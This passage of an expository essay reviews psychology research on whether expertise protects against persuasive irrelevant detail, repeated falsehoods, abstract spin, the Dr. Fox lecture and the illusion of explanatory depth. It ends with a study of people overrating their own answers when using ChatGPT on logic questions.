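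| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson rightly tested the difference between fields directly and found it significant (p = 0.006). The equation raised ratings by 7.9 points more among humanities and social science graduates than among mathematics, science and technology graduates, give or take about 6.5 points. Eriksson also counts medicine among the fields where the effect didn't appear, but the study had only 16 people from medicine, which is too few to tell.

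Both abstracts were social science, so the equation impressed the group that included social scientists but not people who were mostly outsiders to the subject and had probably studied more mathematics. If mathematical training is the reason, protection came from understanding equations rather than from knowing the topic. It would also have carried over to other fields, because people can use their mathematical knowledge when reading anthropology. The results don't suggest that the same engineers would resist an irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobes.

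Eriksson notes that the experiment didn't test this mechanism, and that something other than mathematics may distinguish the groups. Participants reported their own degrees. The figures combine humanities graduates with social scientists, so they don't show whether sociologists did better than historians. General familiarity with research seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

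It's also odd that the scientists and engineers didn't mark the abstract down. An equation that makes no sense in context is a fairly good reason to doubt whoever included it, and the neuroscience experts in the 2008 study marked good explanations down for something milder. An average effect near zero could mean that the scientists and engineers noticed the nonsense and forgave it, or that they skipped the equation and so resisted it without detecting anything wrong.

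*Is Empiricism Innate?* examines a different bias, the tendency to explain basic human abilities as learned even when research finds them in very young infants. The study surveyed 400 academics at 12 American universities, half in sciences of the mind such as psychology, neuroscience and linguistics, and half in natural sciences or the humanities. The mind scientists gave fewer learning-based explanations than the other academics but still showed the bias. Academics as a whole gave fewer than laypeople, but 64% of their explanations were still learning-based.

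The results appear to show a large benefit from training in the field, but they don't establish a smaller one from education in general. Half of the academics were specialists, who could account for the whole difference between academics and laypeople. Comparing only the chemists and literary scholars with the laypeople would show whether general education helps.

### When laypeople show no effect

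All of this assumes that laypeople fall for irrelevant detail, which is now in doubt outside neuroscience. The three failed replications by Lonergan and Nagel, with Kevin Wilson and Brian Meier at Gettysburg College, used materials similar, and in some cases identical, to those of the original ladder research. The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought and may be changing over time.

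Opposite effects in different readers can also cancel out in an average. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) checked one version of this in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility Ratings*, a conference poster on what appear to be the same experiments. They found no difference between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservative and liberal readers.

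Another failed replication is much weaker evidence. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a student project in which reductive detail had no significant effect (p = 0.376). The project also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062). In the ladder study, that difference appeared in all six sciences and was six times as large as the effect of reductive detail. A replication that can't clearly detect the larger effect has little chance of detecting the smaller one.

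The student project is one of 176 replications from a graduate methods course at Stanford, collected in Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates of replicability in psychology*. The students had ten weeks and a small budget, and a typical replication had 59 participants, compared with 101 in the original. About half succeeded. Boyce and colleagues say they do not treat the failures as proof that the original findings were false. Experiments that compared different groups of people, as the ladder study did, replicated less often than experiments that compared the same people under different conditions (average success scores of 0.36 and 0.65).

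In a later project, Boyce and others reran 17 experiments that had failed to replicate once, and 12 failed again. The other five mostly or fully succeeded, with smaller effects than the originals. The researchers speculate that these five succeeded because of larger samples or changes such as attention checks.

The ladder study's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.10 around its estimate of 0.21. Even if 0.21 is exactly right, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about 54% of the time, and three such repeats would all fail about one time in ten. If the Gettysburg experiments were that size, their three failures in a row would be unlucky but not decisive. If each were large enough to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. The strength of the Gettysburg evidence therefore depends heavily on how many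 people took part and on whether the original estimate was inflated.

If adding irrelevant chemistry to a biology explanation doesn't raise laypeople's ratings of it, biologists whose ratings also stay the same haven't been protected from anything. The two groups can then differ only if the chemistry lowers biologists' ratings or raises them, and a rise would be worse than no protection. Researchers who test only biologists and find no change can't tell whether training protected the biologists or the chemistry wouldn't have swayed laypeople either.

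If the effect is real but only 0.21 points, a study with the ladder study's design and precision would need about 960 laypeople and 960 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups, even if expertise removed the effect completely. Comparing chemists' responses to chemistry with their responses to the other five sciences would be harder still, because only two of each chemist's 12 ratings would concern chemistry.

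Because the effect may be changing, experts and laypeople need to give their ratings at about the same time. If experts are compared with laypeople tested several years earlier, and laypeople have become warier since then, part of the experts' apparent advantage would just reflect the difference in dates.

Transfer is still worth testing with neuroscience, where the effect on laypeople has better support, and perhaps with equations. A neuroscientist who resists irrelevant brain facts in psychology could rate the food-sharing abstract with the irrelevant equation, and one of Eriksson's engineers could rate the explanation of the curse of knowledge that mentions the frontal lobes. Researchers can also test whether experts are better at telling good explanations from bad ones outside their field, even if irrelevant details don't sway laypeople.

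### Judging as an outsider

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) gives a philosophical reason to expect little of this protection to carry over. An epistemic trespasser is competent to judge well in one field but passes judgement in another without that competence. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found otherwise, he accused them of fraud and carelessness. The philosopher Colin McGinn likewise published a book on disgust that, according to its reviewers, ignored existing research on the subject.

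On Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who moves to another field may lack its evidence, its skills or both. Their conclusions can still be true, but only by luck. A field can be a set of questions much narrower than an academic discipline, so a biologist may lack expertise in most of biology.

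Many trespassers don't notice that they have crossed a boundary, because the question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". For example, explaining the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A smaller example is whether testosterone helps to explain a lizard's head-bobbing. Head-bobbing is a topic in animal behaviour, while the role of testosterone is a matter of biochemistry, and an expert on either could overestimate how much of the question they are equipped to answer.

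This argument shows that outsiders lack something, but neither it nor a handful of famous blunders shows how often that lack misleads them. The scientists and engineers in Eriksson's experiment were outsiders to anthropology and sociology, yet they did better than the group that included the insiders on the one point the experiment tested.

Some skills also seem to work anywhere. Ballantyne grants in a footnote that Socrates may not have needed to trespass in order to expose the supposed experts of Athens. Socrates drew out contradictions in what they said, and recognising a contradiction may take no knowledge of politics or poetry. The same goes for spotting circularity. The lay readers in the ladder study rated good explanations above bad ones in every science, without graduate training in any of them. (Some of the bad explanations weren't circular, however. They offered irrelevant information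 with no mechanism, and recognising irrelevance can take knowledge.)

The general skill of judging explanations is least reliable when a bad explanation contains the right sort of padding. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an experiment in which 255 people compared good and bad psychological explanations directly. They usually chose the good one, except, according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, when the bad explanation contained neuroscience and the good one didn't. They evidently could recognise a better explanation, since they did so in the other comparisons. Philosophers have had far more practice at this, but it is an empirical question whether that practice still helps when an explanation contains unfamiliar terms.

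Ballantyne distinguishes between investigating a question and holding a confident opinion about it. An outsider who notices that an explanation is circular has good grounds to keep asking for the cause, but not to conclude that the field has no better explanation. When neuroscientists and psychologists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion, any careful reader could check whether their arguments assumed what they set out to prove. Working out what the experiments implied required knowing the science, so the philosopher Al Mele learned it.

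## When experts have the knowledge but do not use it

Ballantyne's trespassers make mistakes because they lack a field's evidence or its skills, but people also make mistakes about things they know. When asked what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, many people say a whale, although they know that the story is about Jonah. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, cite an experiment in which people overlooked errors of this kind more often when the question appeared in an easy-to-read font.

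To catch the error, readers who know about Jonah still have to recall the fact, compare it with the question and notice that the names differ. When the question reads smoothly, they have no reason to start checking. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) point out that when a claim feels true and no alternative comes easily to mind, people may accept it without the more effortful analysis that would show it was false.

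An expert judging an explanation has to go through the same steps. A neuroscientist may know that the frontal lobes take part in many tasks, but this helps only if they think of it when they read that the frontal lobes cause the curse of knowledge. An irrelevant sentence about the brain may be a fairly easy case because it gives the specialist something to object to, which familiar wording or a confident summary may not do.

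### Repeating a falsehood that readers recognise

Repeated statements seem truer than new ones, probably because they are easier to read the second time. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Researchers had long assumed that repetition only swayed people who didn't know the answer.

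Participants judged bare statements, not explanations, and the appeal came from familiarity instead of added detail. Still, the experiment raises a question that matters for experts: does knowledge fail because people don't retrieve it, or because the feeling of ease wins before they try? Fazio and colleagues compared two models. Let *K* be the probability that a reader retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that ease of reading leads to the answer "true", and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. The chance of calling a false statement true is then:

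knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose that *G* is 0.5 and that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. For a reader who retrieves the fact half the time, repetition adds 2.5 percentage points if knowledge comes first and 7.5 if fluency comes first. For an expert who retrieves it 90% of the time, repetition adds 0.5 points if knowledge comes first and 9.5 if fluency comes first. Training that makes facts easier to retrieve therefore protects against repetition only in the model where knowledge comes first.

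Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model did. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this because the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine and assumed that people recognise a falsehood as easily as they confirm a truth. With both problems fixed, neither model fitted clearly better across seven earlier data sets.

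They then ran an experiment to distinguish between the models. In it, 198 online workers judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them much more accurate but did not measurably shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but neither fitted well.

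The newer results are more encouraging for experts because they suggest that knowledge usually outweighs repetition once a reader has retrieved it. But repetition had some effect on how participants judged even the obvious falsehoods, and none of these participants were judging claims from a field they had trained in.

### A prompt at the first reading

Brashier and colleagues tested the effect of directly asking readers to judge whether statements were true. In their third experiment, 68 Duke University students read 100 statements. Half the students rated how interesting each statement was, and the other half rated how true it was. All then rated the truth of these statements and 100 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). A final multiple-choice test measured which facts each student knew. The table shows the average truth ratings for the false statements.

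| First task | Did the student know the right answer? | New falsehoods | Repeated falsehoods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.66 | 2.95 | +0.29 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.44 | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| Rate interest | No | 3.93 | 4.07 | +0.14 |
| Rate truth | No | 3.87 | 4.02 | +0.15 |

Rating truth at the first reading removed the effect of repetition only when the student knew the answer. (The drop of 0.12 was not statistically significant.) The same pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, which had a two-day gap between the first reading and the final ratings.

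The students who rated truth probably spent longer on each statement, as participants did in the first experiment (5.6 seconds against 4.1). But if extra time or general suspicion were enough, the exercise should also have helped with unfamiliar facts, and it did not. Students were also not just repeating their earlier ratings, because that would have removed the effect for unfamiliar facts too.

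On average, students who knew the answer still placed repeated falsehoods on the "false" side of the scale, even after rating how interesting the statements were. But the experiment may understate the effect of repetition in ordinary reading, because the instructions told participants that some statements would be false. According to Brashier and colleagues, Jalbert and colleagues showed that such a warning halves the effect.

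In two experiments with 575 people, Calvillo and Smelter's *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) found that initial accuracy ratings also helped with news headlines. Wanting to be right seems to help less. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports that a $1 bonus for accuracy did not stop repetition from making claims seem truer, even when Brashier's team kept reminding participants of the bonus, and that analytic thinkers responded no better to the money than others did.

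Brashier and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a falsehood did not sway older adults who knew the answer, apparently because they consult what they know without being prompted. Experts may do the same in their own field, where they have used the relevant facts for years.

### Judging in a few seconds

Even experts who are willing to check an explanation have little chance to do so under time pressure. Physical scientists normally reject purpose-based explanations of nature, such as the idea that rain falls so that plants can grow. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012) asked scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, either quickly or with no time limit. The scientists accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when they had to hurry, as did undergraduates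 and members of the public of similar age. They remained accurate on control statements, so they were not simply guessing when rushed.

The scientists accepted fewer purpose-based explanations overall than the two comparison groups did, but their scientific training may not be the reason. In a follow-up described by the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, humanities academics also accepted more of these explanations under time pressure. Overall, they accepted fewer than college students did and no more than the physical scientists did. Either a long education in any subject reduces the error, or people less prone to it stay in education longer.

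This differs from the allure of irrelevant detail because the purpose is the whole explanation, not something added to a sound one. Explaining something by its purpose works for can openers, and the scientist has to remember that it doesn't work for rain.

Biologists show an even more basic confusion under time pressure. Young children tend to think that moving objects are alive and that plants aren't. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009), Goldberg and Thompson-Schill had people classify things as living or nonliving as fast as they could. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. They also had more trouble with nonliving things that were natural or moving, such as boulders, trucks and rivers, than with still, man-made ones such as brooms.

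Biology professors then did the same task. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, they worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught for about 25 years on average. They still had difficulty with plants, though less than the students did, and they did no better than the students with nonliving things.

The biology professors in this experiment know that a tulip is alive, but they had trouble quickly overriding an intuitive link between movement and life. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill infer that expert knowledge of biology builds on childhood ideas without erasing them. The participants did not read any explanations. A referee who spends an afternoon on a paper has plenty of time to override a first impression, but someone following a talk or going through forty abstracts in a morning has much less.

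### Reading only the abstract

An abstract can also leave out what an expert would need for the check. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a randomised experiment on how clinicians read reports of cancer trials. "Spin" here means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. The researchers chose published trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome but had abstracts with favourable conclusions. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then gave 150 clinicians an original and another 150 a rewritten version.

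These readers were well qualified, as they had published or run clinical trials, or reviewed French national grants. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. That article is wrong that the researchers had added the spin.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.030 |
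| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.061 |

Spin raised the estimated benefit by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the effect is modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The average effect of irrelevant neuroscience on laypeople in Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis was about the same size, although the questions were different.

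Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment as more beneficial, even though they also rated the trial as less rigorous. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but did not lower their estimate of the benefit, or did not lower it enough.

Some of the 0.71-point difference may not be a mistake. Some spun abstracts failed to identify the main outcome, reported it incompletely or focused on secondary results that happened to be significant. A clinician who reads such an abstract has less evidence against the treatment than one who reads the rewritten version, and could reasonably be more hopeful about it. But trial investigators know that these omissions often hide a disappointing result. An irrelevant sentence about the brain leaves the rest of the explanation for the expert to judge, whereas spin may remove the important part, so the expert has to notice that something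 is missing and guess what it was.

The extra interest in reading the full article could help correct this, since the article should include the main result. But it would only help clinicians who go on to read it.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

Nonsense should be hard to notice in a lecture, because listeners can't go back over a sentence that puzzled them. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported a demonstration with an actor introduced as Dr. Fox. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesized that if a lecture is impressive enough, even experienced learners can feel satisfied that they have learned from meaningless content.

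Fox looked distinguished and had an impressive, invented biography. As Armstrong (1980) describes it, he spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and took questions for another half hour. The lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. It was heard on three occasions by a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. In a questionnaire they described it as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

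The demonstration had no control group. Every audience heard the empty talk, so nobody knows whether the same people would have rated a sound talk by the same actor much higher. The listeners were also not experts in game theory, and could reasonably have blamed themselves for whatever they failed to follow. Their lack of expertise is less of an excuse for missing the talk's contradictions, which a listener can catch without any mathematics. The talk's appeal came from the speaker's manner, credentials and technical vocabulary, and the study can't separate their effects.

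A later experiment varied content and delivery separately. According to the abstract in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated lectures and took a 26-item test. Lectures with more content got higher ratings when the delivery was dull, but ratings did not depend on content when the delivery was "seductive". Students also scored higher on the test after the seductive lectures, so those lectures may have deserved part of their higher ratings.

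*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014) repeated the 1973 study and rejected the idea that the lecture seduces people into believing they have learned. Students may enjoy an engaging but meaningless lecture while knowing that they learned nothing from it, as Kurtz summarises the finding in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (2014). High ratings for Fox may therefore have measured enjoyment. Another possibility is that asking people whether they learned anything makes them look for something they learned. If so, the question works like Brashier's truth ratings, and an audience that isn't asked may leave with a vaguer and more favourable impression.

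### Making sense as a requirement

Readers may also have a principled reason to value an explanation that makes sense to them. In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues asked whether people think a description must be able to make an event understandable to count as an explanation. They gave 297 online workers stories about scientific accounts of the origin of life, colour experience or gamma-ray bursts. Specialists could understand the account in some stories, but in others nobody ever could, because it was too complex or referred to properties too exotic to grasp. Participants rated how far they agreed that the account was an explanation, from −3 to 3.

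Participants with "extensive science training" had taken at least five college science courses, a group that includes many graduates who have never worked in science. On average, they rated accurate accounts that specialists could understand at 0.77. The rating fell to −1.10 when the account was too exotic for anyone to understand, −0.73 when the text was too complex and −0.37 when a computer simulation was too complex. Only the first drop passed the strict threshold that Braverman and colleagues had set to allow for many comparisons. Among participants with less training, all three drops were larger and passed the threshold, so the study doesn't show that scientific training strengthens the requirement.

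The trained participants' ratings depended less on whether the account was true. They gave true accounts an average of 0.77 and accounts that scientists later showed to be false an average of 0.09. The difference was not significant, but with only 26 and 22 ratings, a real drop of that size could easily go undetected. The less trained participants marked false accounts down by about twice as much.

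Wanting an explanation to be able to make sense to someone is reasonable and is not itself a case of allure. But readers who test this by asking whether the text makes sense to *them* are relying on explanatory satisfaction, and once they feel satisfied they have little reason to check the explanation.

### Experts outside the laboratory

The neuroscience experts who resisted irrelevant brain facts read under much better conditions than these. Their task was to judge a short explanation in front of them. The online survey by Väth and colleagues took about ten minutes, and participants rated each explanation when they first read it, much like Brashier's students who began by rating truth.

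Experts usually read for interest first and may not have to judge a claim until weeks later, when it has become familiar. Their resistance in rating studies could therefore overstate how well protected they are in everyday work, unless they habitually check claims in their own field, as the older adults apparently did with general knowledge. Researchers could test this by having neuroscientists read padded explanations for interest or under time pressure, then rate them two days later.

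The answer matters more now that AI can write fluently on almost any subject, because readers can no longer spot a careless argument by its clumsy writing. None of the experiments above used AI-written text. Studies in which machine learning researchers rated AI-written research ideas come closer to testing this situation.

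## Experts who overrate their own understanding

Readers sometimes don't check an explanation because it reads smoothly, and they may also not check it because they believe they could give it themselves. Experts have the best grounds for believing this about their own field, but if they are wrong, they may not notice what a text leaves out. The usual test of such beliefs comes from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term "illusion of explanatory depth".

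### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, in which people repeatedly judge their own understanding on a seven-point scale:

1. They learn to use the scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener.
2. For four of the 48, they write an explanation in which each step causes the next, and rate themselves again.
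3. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and rate themselves again.
4. They read an expert's explanation, and rate themselves again.

It is hard to fake understanding in the writing task. In a later version by Meyers and colleagues, people had to explain every step by which a quartz watch moves its second hand from one tick to the next. Someone who had been satisfied with "a crystal vibrates" had to explain how the vibration moves the hand.

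People usually rate their understanding lower after writing an explanation. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 online workers rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and rated all six again. The test statistic implies that ratings of the explained device fell modestly, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment omitted the training on how to use the scale, so some of the first ratings may have reflected a looser idea of understanding. Some of the illusion may also be carelessness. According to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post about the 2002 paper, the drop was smaller among people warned what was coming.

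People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures, perhaps because they can test some kinds of knowledge while they rate it. For example, they can try to recall the name of a country's capital. People who have cooked pasta also know from experience whether they can do it. But few people ever have to explain how a zip works, so most haven't found out that they can't.

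Partial knowledge can also mislead experts. People may attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people may also assume they understand the underlying mechanism because they understand what they can observe.

The contrast with procedures has been replicated more consistently than the contrast with stories. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) found no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also found no illusion for common procedures, but did find one for familiar film plots.

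### What a falling rating measures

In all three experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about things they hadn't explained. If failing to explain a zip also makes people doubt that they understand snow, specific gaps in knowledge can't account for the whole drop in how well they think they understand things.

One possible explanation for this is that people often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves than the second, even if nothing happens in between. The second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 people, therefore included a group that wrote no explanation. The groups ended up uneven in size, which suggests that some people quit when asked to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been more introspective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more of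 this selective dropout but smaller effects.

They also describe unpublished work from 2015 by Roeder and Nelson, in which people reported understanding merit pay for teachers less well after explaining how a national flat tax might work. That work had no comparison group that explained nothing, and its results were mixed on whether explaining the same topic lowers ratings more than explaining a different one. *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, a Berkeley dissertation, also disputes the view that the effect is limited to one domain.

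The Waterloo thesis proposes that failing to explain something has two effects, which can be written as a sum:

drop in rating = gaps found in this explanation + general loss of confidence

The thesis used ChatGPT to grade the explanations, and the grades provide evidence for the first term. People's ratings fell further when they had explained an item much worse than they expected to. This held only for items they had explained, as would be expected if the drop for other items is a general loss of confidence.

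The size of the drop also depends on the other items on the list. In the thesis, the illusion disappeared when common procedures were added to the items. A half-point drop therefore isn't a fixed measure of overconfidence, and comparisons between experts and novices need the same list and instructions.

### Well calibrated except in one's own subject

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people with different kinds of expertise to rate their own understanding before and after explaining a topic. They distinguish passive expertise, which people acquire without formal study, from expertise gained through concentrated study. Someone who has spent years around boats might have passive expertise in sailing, while a graduate in fluid dynamics has studied how water moves.

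People with more expertise were more confident that they could explain a wide variety of phenomena. This confidence was unwarranted, and after writing full explanations, they were surprised by the limits of their understanding. For passive expertise, the error depended on education, and more educated people judged themselves accurately. But they too overestimated their understanding of topics from the area they had studied.

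These educated people overrated their understanding of their own field in particular, which is nearly the reverse of what the studies of irrelevant brain facts found. In those studies, specialists were better than outsiders at resisting a padded explanation in their own field. The two results are compatible, because spotting a useless sentence takes much less knowledge than explaining how something works. But the results come from different people, so they don't show that the same specialists both resist padded explanations and overrate their own understanding.

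The general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found doesn't necessarily undermine Fisher and Keil's comparison. If failing to explain something lowers all ratings by the same amount whatever the topic, subtracting the drop for unfamiliar topics from the drop for studied ones removes the effect. It won't cancel out if people lose more general confidence when they fail in their own subject. A chemist, for example, may doubt more of their other knowledge after failing to explain a chemical reaction than after failing to explain a can opener.

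### Forgetting and other possible causes

Fisher and Keil attribute the illusion to people not noticing how much they have forgotten. Someone who once passed an exam on photosynthesis remembers having understood it, and may still remember the outline. They have forgotten the intermediate steps but don't realize it until they try to write them down.

AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which final-year students took an exam much like one from their first-year mechanics course. Biology majors had lost about 55% of their ability to solve the problems and a similar share of their conceptual understanding. Physics majors, who had kept using mechanics, had lost none of their problem-solving ability.

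If forgetting causes the illusion, the illusion should be worst among graduates who have left their subject and mild among people who work with the material every day. Practising experts would still be at risk in the parts of their field they learned for an exam and never used again. For example, a neuroscientist who studies vision might overrate their grasp of the biochemistry of sleep. But the MIT study didn't ask students how much they thought they remembered, so it supports only half of Fisher and Keil's account.

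Alternatively, trained people may apply a stricter standard to the second rating. Writing an explanation of photosynthesis reminds a biologist how much a complete one contains, so the second rating may be lower even if the explanation is good. Independent grading of the explanations could help distinguish this possibility from forgetting. If forgetting causes the drop in ratings, the largest drops should follow explanations with many missing steps, whereas a stricter standard should also lower ratings after good explanations.

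Concern for reputation may also lead experts to overrate their understanding. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because they thought inflation was more desirable to know about. Graduates may feel that they ought to be able to explain their own subject, which would inflate their first rating even if they had forgotten nothing.

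The strongest alternative to the forgetting explanation is that learning a subject creates the overconfidence straight away. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) asked students about invented finance terms. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with the terms than students from a different class. They were also more confident in their ability to answer questions about them, even with incentives. A course on psychology and law had a similar effect, which was still present two years later.

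Students choose their classes, so Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned people in two experiments to a short training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed to know more invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training had not covered, after accounting for their test scores.

Forgetting can't explain this, because people can't forget what they were never taught. Atir and Dunning attribute it partly to people feeling more expert and partly to the outline they had acquired, which lets them think of a plausible but wrong meaning for an unfamiliar term. The same outline could lead graduates to overrate how well they can explain a mechanism, although that is a different task from recognising a term. The outline could produce overconfidence early on, and unnoticed forgetting could add to it later.

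It is less clear whether working scientists have the same problem. Ylikoski argues that we should take the possibility seriously, but the argument draws on experiments with ordinary people. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since any event has many causes and conditions. So a scientist who can't give a complete explanation isn't necessarily under an illusion, and one who treats the explanation as provisional may judge their own understanding accurately.

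Heck recommends formal modelling and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before collecting data. Both resemble the writing task in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. A researcher who has to turn "attention modulates memory" into equations soon finds out whether they know which aspect of memory attention modulates, and by how much.

### Claiming to know terms that don't exist

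Atir and Dunning had already used invented terms in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), a paper on "overclaiming", which means claiming to know things that don't exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people in the first study rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 specific terms. Three of the terms were invented, including "pre-rated stocks".

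People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology in particular, so the results don't just reflect a general tendency to boast.

Both of these studies were correlational. A third added a warning that some of the terms were fictitious. The warning should have made anyone who was only trying to look knowledgeable more careful, but the link between feeling expert and overclaiming was no weaker. Only the fourth study manipulated the feeling of expertise. Some participants took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and they then claimed familiarity with more nonexistent places than other participants did.

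The quiz result shows that feeling expert can cause overclaiming. Real experts may not overclaim more than novices, though, because real training adds knowledge as well as confidence, while an easy quiz adds only confidence. In the finance result, the more self-assured overclaimed more than others with similar actual knowledge. Experts might still do better overall if their extra knowledge outweighs their extra confidence.

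These findings weaken one defence against empty jargon, which is that experts should be able to reject invented terms at once. A chemist who feels sure of knowing the field may mistake an invented word such as "dryholysis" for something they once learned, especially since its parts suggest a meaning, and wrongly believe they know what it means.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about AI judged their own work with it slightly less accurately. In their first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had to send it at least one message per question.

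Participants using ChatGPT answered an average of 12.98 questions correctly but thought they had answered 16.50. People working without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT probably helped. But it didn't help participants tell which answers were right. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy in three areas. The table shows how these ratings correlated with their results. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

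| Self-rated AI literacy | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.17* | −0.06 | 0.21* | 0.13* |
| Critical appraisal | 0.14* | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| Practical application | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24* |

People who reported more technical understanding expected higher scores but didn't get them. The effect was small, with technical understanding accounting for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 questions on average, and those one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated by about 0.8 questions more. That estimate multiplies the correlation between technical understanding and overestimation (0.21) by the standard deviation of the overestimates (about 3.9 questions, calculated from the published averages and correlations).

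Fernandes and colleagues write in their introduction that critical appraisal was also associated with less accurate self-assessment. The table doesn't clearly support this, because the correlation between critical appraisal and the overestimate wasn't significant.

Much of the overestimate seems to have come from misplaced trust in ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would have answered 17.7 questions correctly by itself, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The guesses vary so widely that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but participants who scored exactly 14, whose guesses vary far less, also averaged 17.7. Someone who expects ChatGPT to get nearly 18 right and mostly follows its advice has some reason to expect a score of about 17, and has misjudged the tool more than their own reasoning.

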